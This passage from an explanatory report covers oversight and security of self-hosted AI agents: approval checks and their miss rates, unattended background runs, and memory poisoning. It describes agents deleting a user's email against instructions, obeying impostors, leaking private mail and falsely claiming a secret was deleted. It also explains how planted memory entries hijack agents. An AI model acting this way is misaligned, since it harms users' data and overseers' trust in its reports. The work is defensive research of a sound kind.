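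In the experiment with paid testers, the check missed 11% of the dangerous commands, while the testers missed 86.4%. The miss rate for real sessions is less certain because it is based on about nine misses in 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be between roughly 9% and 30%.

The much higher rate found by Yang and colleagues comes from tasks with deliberately unclear limits. One request, for example, was to delete old experiment files, with no mention that the agent could delete only the user's own. Codex missed 93% of unauthorised actions under such requests and Qwen Code missed 80%. Across the three products, 132 of 143 unauthorised actions broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. Using a stronger model for the check did not reliably help. Results also varied when the check was repeated, with Claude Code's missing 13, 10 and 16 of the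 same 24 actions in three runs.

Adding one sentence about the limits reduced the three products' miss rates to between 8% and 26%, and the checks also blocked less legitimate work. When the agents repeated the tasks with these sentences, they proposed no unauthorised actions in 384 runs. The sentences were complete because the researchers took them from the benchmark's answer key, but a real user will forget something. Even so, the translator is likely to gain more from writing "move only calls with the museum, and only this week" than from approving each calendar change.

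Anthropic found a similar advantage for the check in sessions that its safety system flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of these sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Anthropic concedes that switching to the check is "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully, and it still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to live systems.

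### Estimating how many harmful actions get through

A miss rate means little without the number of actions it applies to. The expected number of harmful actions that get through is:

actions × harmful share × share missed

If an agent attempts 1,000 actions a month, 0.5% of them would be harmful, and the approval process misses 20% of the harmful ones, then one of the five harmful actions gets through each month. The 0.5% is an assumption, since the harmful share depends on the agent, its permissions and its tasks.

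| Case | Actions a month | Harmful share | Share missed | Harmful actions that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 1,000 | 0.5% | 20% | 1 |
| Ten times as many actions | 10,000 | 0.5% | 20% | 10 |
| Riskier tasks | 1,000 | 2% | 20% | 4 |
| Narrower permissions and clearer instructions | 1,000 | 0.05% | 20% | 0.1, or about one in ten months |
| Miss rate of Anthropic's check on real cases | 1,000 | 0.5% | 17% | 0.85 |
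| Miss rate of Anthropic's paid testers | 1,000 | 0.5% | 86.4% | 4.3 |
| Never ask | 1,000 | 0.5% | 100% | 5 |

The results are averages. In the starting case, if actions are independent, the chance of at least one harmful action getting through in a month is 1 − (1 − 0.005 × 0.2)^1,000, or about 63%. The expected number over a year is 12. In practice, actions are rarely independent, because one misunderstood instruction can cause a series of errors. Incidents will therefore tend to cluster, with quiet months between them.

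Background work quickly raises the first factor, the number of actions. An agent that wakes every half hour and takes three actions each time reaches about 1,000 actions a week. Even if a check's miss rate stayed constant, it would then let through about four times as many harmful actions a month as in the starting case. Narrower permissions reduce the share of harmful actions before any check runs.

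A check that wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions would block about four of this agent's harmless actions a month. At 37%, the rate for Claude Code's check when requests are unclear, it would block nearly 370, and most users would turn it off.

### Sorting actions by reversibility, audience and cost

The calculation counts a misfiled draft and a disclosed home address as one harmful action each. A designer also needs to know how much harm each action could do in order to decide which ones deserve a person's attention.

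Reversibility depends on whether the user can undo the action and would notice in time to do so. If a program can undo the action, the check can examine the results before deciding whether to allow it. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that runs each command of a coding agent in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and records what changes. A second model compares those changes with the user's request, and the system then keeps or reverses them. Checking the results helps because the same command can delete temporary files in one project and the source code in another. On one benchmark, 6.7% of tasks ended in harm with this system, compared with at least 14.8% with each of six existing approval systems. The method works for changes to files but not for actions that can't be undone, such as sending an email.

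Audience means who will see the result. A mistake in a private draft affects only the translator, while one in a message to a client can damage a working relationship. The agent should be more cautious when strangers or the public will see the result, because the user knows less about what they will do with the information. Cost covers money and any other loss, including physical danger in Robb's case.

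The most serious of the three answers should decide how the runtime treats an action:

| Action | Can the user undo it? | Who sees it? | Possible cost | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Save a draft reply | Yes | The user | Almost none | Allow |
| Add a call to the user's own calendar | Yes | The user | A missed or double-booked call | Allow and notify |
| Confirm a call with the museum | No, only correct it | A known client | Some embarrassment | Ask, or allow for this client and this type of message |
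| Accept an offer from a buyer | Only with the buyer's consent | A stranger | The price of the item | Ask, with a minimum price in the runtime |
| Send a home address | No | A stranger | Physical danger | Ask every time |
| Change the agent's own permissions | Yes, if the user notices | The user | Everything the new permissions allow | Never allow the agent to do it |

The runtime has to sort actions by their content as well as their type. An agent might send a Marketplace reply to "Is the keyboard still available?" or "Where do you live?", but only the second reply would contain an address. Yan built a program that sorts tools into categories by their descriptions. Its choice of the main kind of action matched that of human reviewers for 90 of 100 unfamiliar tools. But it would put both replies in the same category because it doesn't read what the agent sends through a tool.

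### What an approval request must show

A user can miss a mistake in an agent's request for permission even when every detail in the request is correct. Hossain and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals of some invoices. The agent later asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The user has approved the recipient and the file name looks ordinary, but the file contains the individual invoices. To see the mistake, the user has to remember the original instruction and know how the agent made the file.

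The researchers gave each of four groups a different request screen:

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The details, the user's instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
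| The same information, organised around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The difference between the last two screens could be due to chance, and participants reported a much higher workload with both than with the short description. At 18 requests a day, the last screen would take the user about ten minutes and the first about five, so it makes sense to keep the full version for the few actions that most need it.

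Hossain and colleagues recommend that an approval request quote the user's original instruction and show the exact action, recipient and file. The runtime should supply these details from its own records, because the agent's description may be wrong. If any detail changes after the user approves, the runtime should require approval again. The request should also state in one sentence the combined effect of this action and the earlier steps, link to the evidence, and note anything the system couldn't establish.

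Two further details follow from the Robb case. The request should say whether the user can undo the action, and exactly what an "always allow" answer would cover. For Robb's keyboard, with an invented price and instruction, it might have read:

> Should I accept $60 for the keyboard from a buyer you haven't dealt with before, and send them your home address for a pickup tonight? You asked for help "answering buyers" and set a minimum of $60. The buyer will still have your address even if you cancel the sale. Your approval would cover only this sale.

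The choices below it could be to allow both actions, accept the offer without sending the address, or refuse. A refusal also needs a clear effect. One practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* had refused several requests, but the agent continued by another approach, and the practitioner could not tell whether it was still staying within the limit. The runtime should therefore record the outcome the user refused, so that it can block the agent from reaching it with a different tool.

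## Running the agent when nobody is watching

An approval request works only if someone is there to answer it. When the museum writes at midnight, the translator is asleep, so the assistant must either wait until morning or act without approval. Whoever runs the assistant needs to know what triggers the model, what text it then receives, and which limits still apply when nobody is watching.

### How a background run starts and ends

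OpenClaw's documentation describes a program called the Gateway, which runs continuously on the owner's computer or server and holds the connections to mail and messaging services. The Gateway also contains the scheduler, according to OpenClaw's *How automations work*. The model cannot start itself, so no job starts if the Gateway is not running.

A run can start on a schedule, in response to an event such as a new email, or at a heartbeat, a regular wake-up when the agent checks whether there is anything to do. OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration* describes the current version, in which setup creates one heartbeat job that runs every 30 minutes and waits if the main conversation is busy. The owner can restrict the job to certain hours or delete it.

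The Gateway then assembles the model's input text from the job's prompt, files containing the agent's instructions and a profile of the user, stored memory, and short notes attached to the job. *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that the model processes a background run exactly like a conversation, except that an automatic prompt replaces the user's message.

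The type of run determines how much earlier conversation the model receives. A heartbeat normally continues the main conversation, so the model sees what the translator wrote that afternoon. An isolated run starts with no earlier conversation. Other jobs include the end of the conversation in which the user created them, or keep their own history between runs.

The model now works in the usual loop of tool requests and results. In isolated runs, OpenClaw tells the model that nobody is present to clarify or approve anything, and that its last reply must be the finished result. If an agent created the job, the run can use only the tools that agent had at the time, and the agent cannot add more later.

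When the work is done, the model decides whether to notify the user. If its reply is "NO_REPLY", the Gateway sends nothing. Otherwise the Gateway delivers the reply, which for the standard heartbeat goes to the owner as a direct message. The "NO_REPLY" option spares the translator up to 48 messages a day saying that nothing happened. But if the model misreads an email, it also decides whether that email is worth mentioning. Reporting technical failures depends less on the model's judgement, because the Gateway records them as errors and can send a notice to an address the owner has chosen.

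Finally, the Gateway saves the result in a run history. If the Gateway crashes partway through a run, it marks the run as interrupted. It retries some timed jobs once and prompts the agent to check what it had already done, but OpenClaw does not guarantee that each action happens exactly once. If a run stops just after sending the museum a reply, a retry might send the reply again.

### How conversations and background runs affect each other

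Background runs and ordinary conversations use the same memory, files and tools. Suppose that during a heartbeat at two in the morning, the agent reads that the museum's offices close on Fridays this month. It saves "museum closed on Fridays", omitting "this month", and replies "NO_REPLY". In December the translator asks for dates for a call, and the agent leaves out every Friday. The list looks reasonable, so the translator has no reason to question it. An attacker could also plant such a note, which the next section covers.

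Information can also fail to pass between the two. The translator writes in the main conversation, "Leave the museum to me this week." An isolated job that starts at midnight does not load that conversation, so it may still send the museum a reminder unless the agent saved the instruction to memory.

Users rarely see either problem develop. Zhang and colleagues observe that agents usually hide their tool use from the chat and that people do not routinely inspect stored memory, which grows too large to check by hand. OpenClaw's *Heartbeat* describes an earlier version of OpenClaw in which the web chat hid both heartbeat prompts and replies saying that all was well, although the transcript could still contain them. The user and the model could therefore work from different versions of the same conversation. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026)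 adds that stored sessions can carry an error into other messaging channels, and to other users if several people share the agent.

Hermes Agent separates heartbeats from scheduled jobs more sharply. A heartbeat continues the current conversation, while each scheduled job starts a new one, according to Nous Research's *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)*. Starting a new conversation keeps an old misunderstanding in the chat from affecting the job, but the job also misses any useful instructions the user gave there.

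### The deleted inbox

In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, connected OpenClaw to her main mailbox. She told it to suggest what to archive or delete, but "don't action until I tell you to" (TechBriefly, 2026). The agent had worked well for weeks on a small test inbox, but on the real one it deleted more than 200 emails. Yue told it to stop from her phone, but wrote on February 23 that she "couldn't stop it" that way. She had to run to the Mac mini hosting the agent.

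The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only that the agent "attempted" to delete emails, but TechBriefly and Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok* say it did delete emails.

Yue believes the failure happened because her large mailbox filled the context window, and the compaction summary that replaced the history left out her instruction to wait. This is an inference, but it fits how compaction works. It would also explain why weeks of testing gave no warning, since a small inbox may never fill the window. Ahmed (2026), in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*, reports that Yue called moving from the test to the full inbox a "rookie mistake". Tests of an unattended agent should therefore run long enough to trigger compaction several times, then check that each restriction still works.

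OpenClaw already had a partial safeguard. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), based on tests of the software that same month, describes a step that prompts the agent to save important information before compaction. The safeguard is partial because it depends on the model recognising which information is important.

A limit that exists only in the context window can be lost without anyone withdrawing it. If Yue had put the instruction in a file that the runtime loads on every turn, the runtime would have restored it after compaction, but the model could still have disregarded it. Denying the agent permission to delete mail, or having the runtime block each deletion until she approved it, would have prevented unapproved deletions regardless of what the summary omitted. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* reports that the agent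 later apologised and promised not to do it again. That promise had no effect on later sessions unless the runtime stored it.

### The Agents of Chaos study

Over two weeks, Shapira and colleagues had twenty AI researchers talk to agents like Yue's and try to make them fail. The team set up six OpenClaw agents, each on its own virtual machine with 20 gigabytes of storage. Four used Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, and two used Claude Opus 4.6. The agents had email accounts, access to the chat service Discord and unrestricted use of the command line, and they could rewrite their own instructions. The paper describes eleven cases in which something went wrong and five in which the agents resisted.

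Several failures arose because the agents had no reliable way to tell whom they should obey. One researcher, who was not the owner, invented an urgent deadline and got an agent to give him a list of 124 emails, then the text of nine that had nothing to do with him. Another agent refused to reveal a Social Security number contained in an email but forwarded the whole email, including the number, when asked to. Another researcher changed his Discord display name to match the owner's. The agent detected this in their existing channel because his account number had not changed. But in a new private channel, it accepted the false name, deleted its own memory and instruction files, and gave him administrative access.

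The agents also reported finishing tasks they had not finished. One agreed to delete an email containing a researcher's secret but had no tool for deleting mail. After the researcher pressed it, the agent wiped the email program on its own machine and said the secret was gone. The email was still in the mailbox at the mail provider, and the agent's owner had to set up the program again.

For someone planning to leave an agent running, the most relevant failures are tasks that never ended. When a researcher asked one agent to keep watching a file, it started two background scripts with no stopping condition and declared the setup complete. Two agents told to answer each other's messages kept going for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. In another test, the agents accepted email attachments of about 10 megabytes each without warning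 the owner, and the mail server stopped working after ten emails.

Some attacks failed. One agent rejected instructions hidden in encoded text and in an image, as well as more than 14 variations of fake administrator commands. Another refused to alter stored emails directly, even though it shared storage with the mail server and the researcher argued at length that altering them was allowed.

The study shows that these failures can happen but not how often. Shapira and colleagues did not try to measure rates, and they left some unsuccessful attempts out of the paper. They also used an early version of the software and gave the agents far more power than a careful owner would. The study is further limited as evidence about unattended work because bugs often stopped scheduled jobs and heartbeats from starting, and people prompted most of the agents' actions. Even after the team fixed its setup,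 the agents did not pursue longer goals unless someone told them to. Most of the failures therefore began with a person talking to an agent while its owner was not supervising the exchange. An agent is in the same situation every night if strangers can write to its mailbox.

### Controls outside the model

The first control is isolation, which limits what a faulty or hijacked agent can reach on the computer. A container separates a group of programs from the rest of the system but still shares the core of its operating system. A virtual machine has its own operating system, and a separate device shares no hardware with the owner's main computer. OpenClaw supports containers and other sandboxes, but OpenClaw's *The trust boundary* states that sandboxing is off by default. Commands then run directly on the owner's machine, and OpenClaw confirms that they run without approval prompts. Isolation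 protects the computer but not the accounts connected to it. Yue's mail would have been just as exposed if the agent had run on a Mac mini that held nothing else, because the agent had permission to delete it.

Limits on outgoing connections determine which internet addresses the agent's programs can contact. OpenClaw's standard container has no network access, so a malicious script inside it cannot upload files to an attacker's server. But the Gateway runs outside the container and stays connected to mail and chat, so an agent with permission to send mail can still send private information to anyone. The agents in Shapira and colleagues' study did this when strangers asked for such information.

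Keeping credentials outside the sandbox prevents the agent from finding and reusing them the way the coding agent did with the token in the PocketOS case. The Gateway can hold the mail password and make each request, so the model never sees it. When OpenClaw sends coding work to a temporary cloud machine, that machine receives a credential that expires after ten minutes instead of a lasting key to GitHub, the model provider or a cloud account. This prevents theft of the credentials, but the agent can still misuse the access they give. It can delete a message without knowing the password if the Gateway accepts the request.

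Caps on time and spending end work that has run too long. By default, OpenClaw stops an isolated agent run after 60 minutes and a simple command after ten. A script is limited to 50 tool calls, which its author can raise to at most 200. A spending limit at the model provider can cover all runs together. These caps do little against damage that happens very quickly or very slowly. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds. The two agents that talked for nine days used fewer than 7,000 tokens a day on average, in many short exchanges that no limit on a single run would have caught. An alert for any job that nobody had looked at for a week would have been more useful in that case.

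An approval queue lets the agent prepare a risky action at night and leave it for the owner to approve in the morning. In OpenClaw, if a command in an agent's job needs approval, the Gateway sends a request to the owner's connected devices and the run waits. If the owner chooses "Always allow", later runs of the job can repeat the action without asking. *Viral AI, Invisible Risks*, by the security company Trend Micro, notes that OpenClaw does not require human approval for any action, so the queue exists only if the owner configures it. A queued action can also become outdated while it waits. The museum may have withdrawn its midnight request by eight, so the runtime should check the mailbox and calendar again before it carries out an approved action. If fifteen requests are waiting at breakfast, approval fatigue may lead the owner to approve them without reading them carefully.

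A stop control must reach the runtime without passing through the model. A "stop" message may reach the model as more text to interpret, or wait until the current run finishes. An agent studied by Shapira and colleagues announced more than a dozen times that it was done responding, but replied whenever someone new addressed it because it had no way to turn off its own messages. OpenClaw's Stop button cancels the run itself, and the Gateway does not retry it. However, a recurring job still starts at its next scheduled time, so an owner who presses Stop at 2:10 may face the same problem at 2:30 unless they also disable the job. Programs that an earlier run started can also keep running.

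The owner should test the control from a phone, away from home, while the agent is doing something harmless. If the owner cannot reach the agent's computer, they can withdraw the agent's access at the mail provider, though this may not take effect immediately. Neither method undoes what the agent has already done.

Snapshots and backups let the owner restore lost data. A snapshot is a copy of a disk or database at one moment, and it helps only if the agent cannot delete it, as the agent at PocketOS could. The backup should therefore belong to a different account, with credentials that are never on the agent's machine. Mail and calendar entries stored elsewhere need their own backups, because a snapshot of that machine will not include them. No backup can recall a message that a client has read. Restoring an old copy can also bring back a false memory or a job that the owner had deleted, so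 the owner should pause all schedules before restoring and review them afterward.

### Exposed installations and who must patch them

All these controls depend on keeping outsiders from taking over the Gateway. By default, it accepts connections only from the computer it runs on. Owners who want to reach it from elsewhere are supposed to use an encrypted tunnel, but many have connected it directly to the public internet.

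*OpenClaw in the Wild*, by the internet-scanning company Censys, reports 21,639 exposed installations on January 31, 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* reports that another company, SecurityScorecard, counted 40,214. Later counts differ even more. longform.social cites 135,000 from SecurityScorecard in February and 63,070 that Censys confirmed on March 31. Claw Times, summarising an interview by the technology site VentureBeat, reports that a security executive found almost half a million in a live search.

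The searches counted different things, so these figures can't be read as growth over time. In January, Censys searched for web pages titled with OpenClaw's earlier names, Moltbot and Clawdbot, so it would have missed pages with any other title. SecurityScorecard counted 40,214 installations at only 28,663 internet addresses, so counting addresses would have given a total almost 30% lower. The half-million figure is the weakest of the five because it is about eight times Censys's confirmed count and comes second-hand from a single live search. A safe estimate for early 2026 is tens of thousands of installations.

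An exposed installation has not necessarily been hacked. SecurityScorecard classed 63% of the installations it observed as vulnerable, but linked only 549 to earlier breach activity. Current versions of OpenClaw reject outside connections unless the owner has set up a way to authenticate them. An installation can also disappear from the counts and remain at risk, because an owner who closes the port, the numbered channel through which outsiders connect, is still running the same outdated software. Wang and colleagues cite a finding by the company Oasis Security that a malicious web page the user visited could hijack an agent running only on the user's own computer.

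Claw Times reports that OpenClaw has no central way to update or shut down installations, so administrators have to update each one by hand. Anyone who approves a self-hosted agent should therefore name someone to install updates and a substitute for when that person is on holiday. An employer also needs a list of its installations, because sometimes no administrator knows that one exists. Trend Micro cites a report that one in five organisations had OpenClaw running without approval from their IT department. Updates give attackers fewer ways in, but Trend Micro acknowledges that a fully updated agent can still misread a task or follow an injected instruction.

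### Reconstructing a night's work

Suppose the translator wakes to find that the museum call has moved from three to four, with no message explaining why. The assistant's own account is weak evidence, so the translator needs a log that the runtime wrote at the time. A sufficient one might look like this:

| Time | Log entry | What the translator learns |
|---|---|---|
| 01:30 | The Gateway skipped a heartbeat because another job was running | The gap in the record has an explanation |
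| 02:00 | A heartbeat started with instruction file version 14 and memory version 88; the entry names the model | Which rules and notes the model received |
| 02:00 | The agent read message 5512 from the museum | Where the request came from |
| 02:01 | The runtime compacted the context and saved both the original text and the summary | Whether an instruction was lost |
| 02:01 | The agent asked the calendar to move the call from 15:00 to 16:00, under an "always allow" rule from November 3 | The exact action and who authorised it |
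| 02:01 | The calendar service confirmed the new time | Whether the change really happened |
| 02:02 | The agent added "museum prefers four o'clock" to memory | What later runs will load |
| 02:02 | The model replied "NO_REPLY" | Why no message arrived |
| 02:03 | The run ended normally and left no programs running | Whether anything continued afterward |

The translator can use these entries to move the call back to its original time, remove the note from memory and withdraw the "always allow" rule. Without the memory entry, the translator might correct the calendar and see the same change the following week.

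Existing agents record some of this. When Hermes Agent skips a scheduled run of a recurring job, it logs the skip and the reason, according to Nous Research's *Cron Internals*. OpenClaw's run history lists commands that were still running when an isolated job ended. According to OpenClaw, however, heartbeats in the earlier version created no task records, so the owner had to look for heartbeats in the conversation transcript. Jin and colleagues list traceability among the problems that OpenClaw has yet to solve. Ahmed reports that speakers discussed Yue's case on the main stage at the Mobile World Congress in March 2026, where the AI researcher Kate Crawford called for audits that follow an agent's actions from beginning to end and establish who is responsible.

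The runtime should store the log where the agent cannot change or delete entries. Shapira and colleagues' agents kept daily logs in their own workspace, where they could modify any file, and the agent that accepted an impostor as its owner deleted files that recorded its dealings with people. The log also needs protection from outsiders, because a complete one contains the text of private mail. Recording message numbers instead of full messages reduces that risk, but then the translator can work out what the agent did overnight only while the original messages still exist.

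## Protecting memory from false and planted entries

The false note "museum prefers four o'clock" came from the agent's own mistake. In memory poisoning, an attacker plants a false or harmful entry in an agent's memory so that it affects later sessions.

### Forms of memory

Agents store memory in four main forms, and one agent may use several.

| Form | How it reaches the model | Reach of a false entry |
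|---|---|---|
| Instruction file | The runtime loads the whole file at the start of every session | Every session |
| Notes file or list | The runtime loads all of it, or the agent opens it when needed | Every session, or those in which the agent opens it |
| Database searched by similarity | The runtime finds the entries closest in meaning to the current message | Sessions on a related subject |
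| Summary | A short version replaces a longer history | Every later step that relies on the summary |

In OpenClaw, the first two forms are plain text files that the owner can read. A similarity database is harder to inspect. It represents the meaning of each entry as a list of numbers and compares these with the numbers for the current message. Some systems store raw pieces of conversation this way. Others, such as the open-source Mem0, use a second model to extract individual facts and reconcile them with existing entries.

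*A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) follows an entry through six phases, from writing to deletion. For example, the agent writes the museum note at two in the morning, and the software later merges it with an older note about the curator's hours, producing "museum staff are available only in the afternoon". When the translator next asks for possible times, the runtime retrieves the merged note and the agent offers only afternoons. If a colleague's agent shares the same store, it does so too. The translator then finds and deletes the original note, but the merged one remains.

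### Why an entry acts like a setting

Microsoft's *Secure agentic AI systems* describes memory as a "configuration layer", because an entry can later determine which tool an agent chooses or which requests it refuses. Users may never have seen such an entry, though they would know about a setting they had changed themselves.

A model may also follow an instruction stored in memory that it would have ignored in an email. Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2026) point out in *Trojan Hippo Bench* that runtimes often place retrieved entries in the system prompt, the part of the context that holds the developer's instructions. Developers train models to give that part more weight than the text of an email.

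A defence that examines one conversation at a time is likely to miss a planted memory, because the harmful email arrives in one conversation and the harmful action happens in another, perhaps weeks later. In the first, the agent reads mail and saves a note, as it does every day. In the second, it consults a note while helping its user. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) reviewed research up to April 2026 and found no benchmark for attacks that build up across sessions. Several groups have since published such benchmarks.

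### Experiments with planted entries

In early attacks, the attacker edited the agent's memory directly. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) showed that an ordinary user could poison it just by asking questions. The agents tested saved past answers in a memory bank that all users shared, and retrieved those from similar questions as worked examples. The attacker's questions led the agent to produce and save faulty reasoning, such as treating one patient's records as another's. When a victim asked a similar question, the agent copied the faulty example.

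The researchers tested three agents, for shopping, medical records and general questions, on GPT-4 and GPT-4o. On average, 98.2% of the malicious records entered memory, and 76.8% of attacks produced the intended reasoning. The attack depends on a shared memory bank, so it would not work on the translator's private assistant unless someone took over the account.

Das and colleagues simulate an attacker who only has to send one malicious email. The assistant reads it and then completes up to 100 harmless sessions before the user mentions a private matter concerning finance, health, law, tax or identity. The attack succeeds if the assistant emails those details to the attacker. The researchers used an automated search to refine the attacks for each subject, form of memory and defence, and measured success on new cases. Jiang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *PerMIT*, later ran the benchmark on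 other models. The table shows success rates without any defence. The first two columns of results come from Das and colleagues and the other three from Jiang and colleagues.

| Form of memory | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5-mini | Kimi K2.5 | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| List loaded in every session | 85% | 15% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Extracted facts (Mem0) | 80% | 85% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
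| Pieces of conversation searched by similarity | 85% | 80% | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| Recent history kept in the context window | 100% | 60% | 80% | 20% | 0% |

Some models resist this attack better than others, but success also depends on how closely the attack fits its target. When Das and colleagues took attacks tuned for GPT-5-mini and used them unchanged on GPT-5, 70% worked against the similarity search and none against Mem0. Chance also matters, since success with the similarity search varied with a standard deviation of 43 percentage points when the harmless sessions were reordered. A zero in the table means that these particular attacks failed, and a search for attacks tuned to that model might find some that work.

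*MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, on a broader set of 1,227 cases. An attack counted as successful if the model's later answer matched what the attacker wanted. Without a defence, attacks succeeded in 62.6% of cases on average. GPT-4o had the lowest rate (54.7%) and GPT-5 the highest (66.9%), so a newer model was no protection. Entries that arrived through tools or other agents did more damage than those in the user's messages.

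The cases fall into three groups. Attacks that used one openly false entry succeeded 45.4% of the time. Attacks that spread the falsehood over several entries, each plausible alone, succeeded 51.7% of the time. Attacks using entries that had no effect until a certain subject came up succeeded 76.7% of the time.

In "When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell", Zhang and colleagues used a stricter standard, counting an attack as successful only if the agent stored the false entry, gave the user no sign of it, and acted on it in a new session. Each test placed one malicious email among harmless ones on a working mail server. They trained a model to write these emails by having it practise on their own agent, then made one attempt at each of 56 new cases.

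| Model | Complete success in a background run | Complete success in a conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 91.1% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.5% | 75.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.4% | 71.4% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 78.6% | 21.4% |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 75.0% | 42.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71.4% | 48.2% |

Background runs were more vulnerable than conversations because the user sees less of them. MiniMax-M2.5 stored nearly every false entry in conversations too, but its long replies usually revealed the attack. The emails also succeeded completely in 82.1% of background runs on Hermes Agent, which the researchers had not used for training. Simple hand-written attacks never succeeded completely on GPT-5.4 or Claude Sonnet 4.6.

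These rates probably overstate how often a stored falsehood changes behaviour. Zhang and colleagues began with 200 false entries, inserted each one directly into an OpenClaw agent's memory, and kept only the 108 that had the intended effect.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted every attack in Jiang and colleagues' test but failed most of Zhang and colleagues' background tests. The most likely explanation is that safety training leads a model to refuse to send a user's tax details to a stranger but doesn't stop it from storing an ordinary fact or preference that happens to be false. Consistent with this, Zhang and colleagues found that agents stored false entries about cybersecurity as readily as other false entries but acted on them less often.

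### Errors without an attacker

Many false entries start out true. "The curator is on sick leave" stops being true in March, and "museum closed on Fridays" was true for only one month, which the agent left out of the entry. An out-of-date entry can still help explain a past decision, so the runtime needs a record of the period each entry covers as well as its subject.

Other entries were unsupported from the start. If the translator writes "I might stop taking legal work", the assistant may save "does not take legal work" and turn down a client. Lin and colleagues describe an experiment by Mao and colleagues in which a user made a claim in one session and the researchers tested the agent in another. The stored notes sometimes stated the claim more confidently than the user had. Rewriting the notes reduced the agent's reliance on them.

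An agent's replies can then reinforce the error. In simulations by Kaneko and colleagues, also described in the survey, agents repeated or assumed personal details about their users, and the users' answers strengthened the stored profile.

A memory search can also return another person's entries when many users share one store, as Mudgal and colleagues found. Keeping separate stores, filtering by owner before the search, or checking the owner of each result was enough to prevent this. The software must enforce ownership, because a model can't tell from an entry like "prefers calls after two" whose preference it is.

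Bad instructions can also come from the model itself. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that models in training had written unauthorised instructions into their own summaries.

### How long an entry stays dangerous

A false entry that the agent rarely retrieves can still do harm, because over many sessions the agent will probably retrieve it at least once. If the agent retrieves the entry in 5% of sessions, and sessions are independent, the chance that it does so at least once in 60 sessions is 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95%.

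If the entry expires after 10 sessions, that chance falls to 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%, and the average number of uses falls from 3 to 0.5.

| Share of sessions in which the agent retrieves the entry | At least one use in 60 sessions | At least one use if it expires after 10 | Average uses without and with expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 45% | 10% | 0.6 and 0.1 |
| 5% | 95% | 40% | 3 and 0.5 |
| 20% | Over 99.9% | 89% | 12 and 2 |
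| 100% | 100% | 100% | 60 and 10 |

Expiry is therefore most effective against entries that are retrieved only when a rare subject comes up. It cannot prevent the first use of an entry in a file that loads in every session. Real sessions are also less independent than the calculation assumes. A translator working on one catalogue for a week may retrieve the same entry every day.

True entries expire too. One that the agent needs in 5% of sessions has a 60% chance of expiring before its first use, and if it does, the translator has to explain the museum's payment terms again. Restarting the ten-session limit whenever the agent uses an entry would keep recently used true entries, but it would also keep false ones longer. A false entry with a 20% retrieval rate would average about eight uses before it expires, instead of two.

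A safer rule sets the expiry limit by the kind of entry. The runtime could keep the payment terms until the translator changes them, and let anything it inferred from an email expire soon. For an agent that runs in the background, the limit should be in days rather than sessions, because if every half-hourly heartbeat counted as a session, a ten-session limit would pass in five hours. Gao and colleagues list expiry as a subject for future tests, so the case for it still rests on calculations like this one.

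### Recording the source of each entry

Microsoft recommends that every entry record its source, the identity behind it, when it was written and which version of the model wrote it. These labels protect memory only if the runtime applies a rule to them. Das and colleagues tested three such rules, along with a limit on the length of entries. The table shows the results for Gemini 3.1 Pro with the similarity search. The third column is the average success rate across seven kinds of ordinary task.

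| Rule | Attacks that succeed | Ordinary tasks completed | Main loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 99% | None |
| Store only what the user writes | 5% | 89% | The agent forgets its own suggestions: recall falls from 95% to 25% |
| Store nothing from a session that reads the inbox | 5% | 71% | The agent remembers nothing from those sessions |
| Cut each entry to 80 characters | 30% | 89% | Longer entries lose part of their meaning |
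| Block sending once a session has read the inbox or an entry derived from it | 0% | 71% | The agent cannot reply to email |

The losses fall unevenly, which the averages don't show. The last rule takes nothing away from someone who uses an agent only to search old mail. But the translator uses the assistant mostly to answer the museum, and under that rule would have to send every reply personally. The length limit did not protect the list loaded in every session, where 85% of attacks still succeeded because attackers could shorten their entries.

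The agent also has to keep labels when it rewrites text. If it summarises an email and saves the summary, the new entry should carry the email's label. Otherwise, an outsider's claim will later look like the agent's own knowledge. The last rule in the table handles this by marking everything the agent writes after reading outside text.

Das and colleagues proved that this rule stops their attack if the software applies every label. Jiang and colleagues then found that the code did not meet the proof's conditions. The tool for searching email recorded the session as untrusted in one place, while the tool for sending email checked another. With the model GLM-5, four of 40 attacks succeeded, although the rule should have blocked them all.

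### Screening entries and weighing them at retrieval

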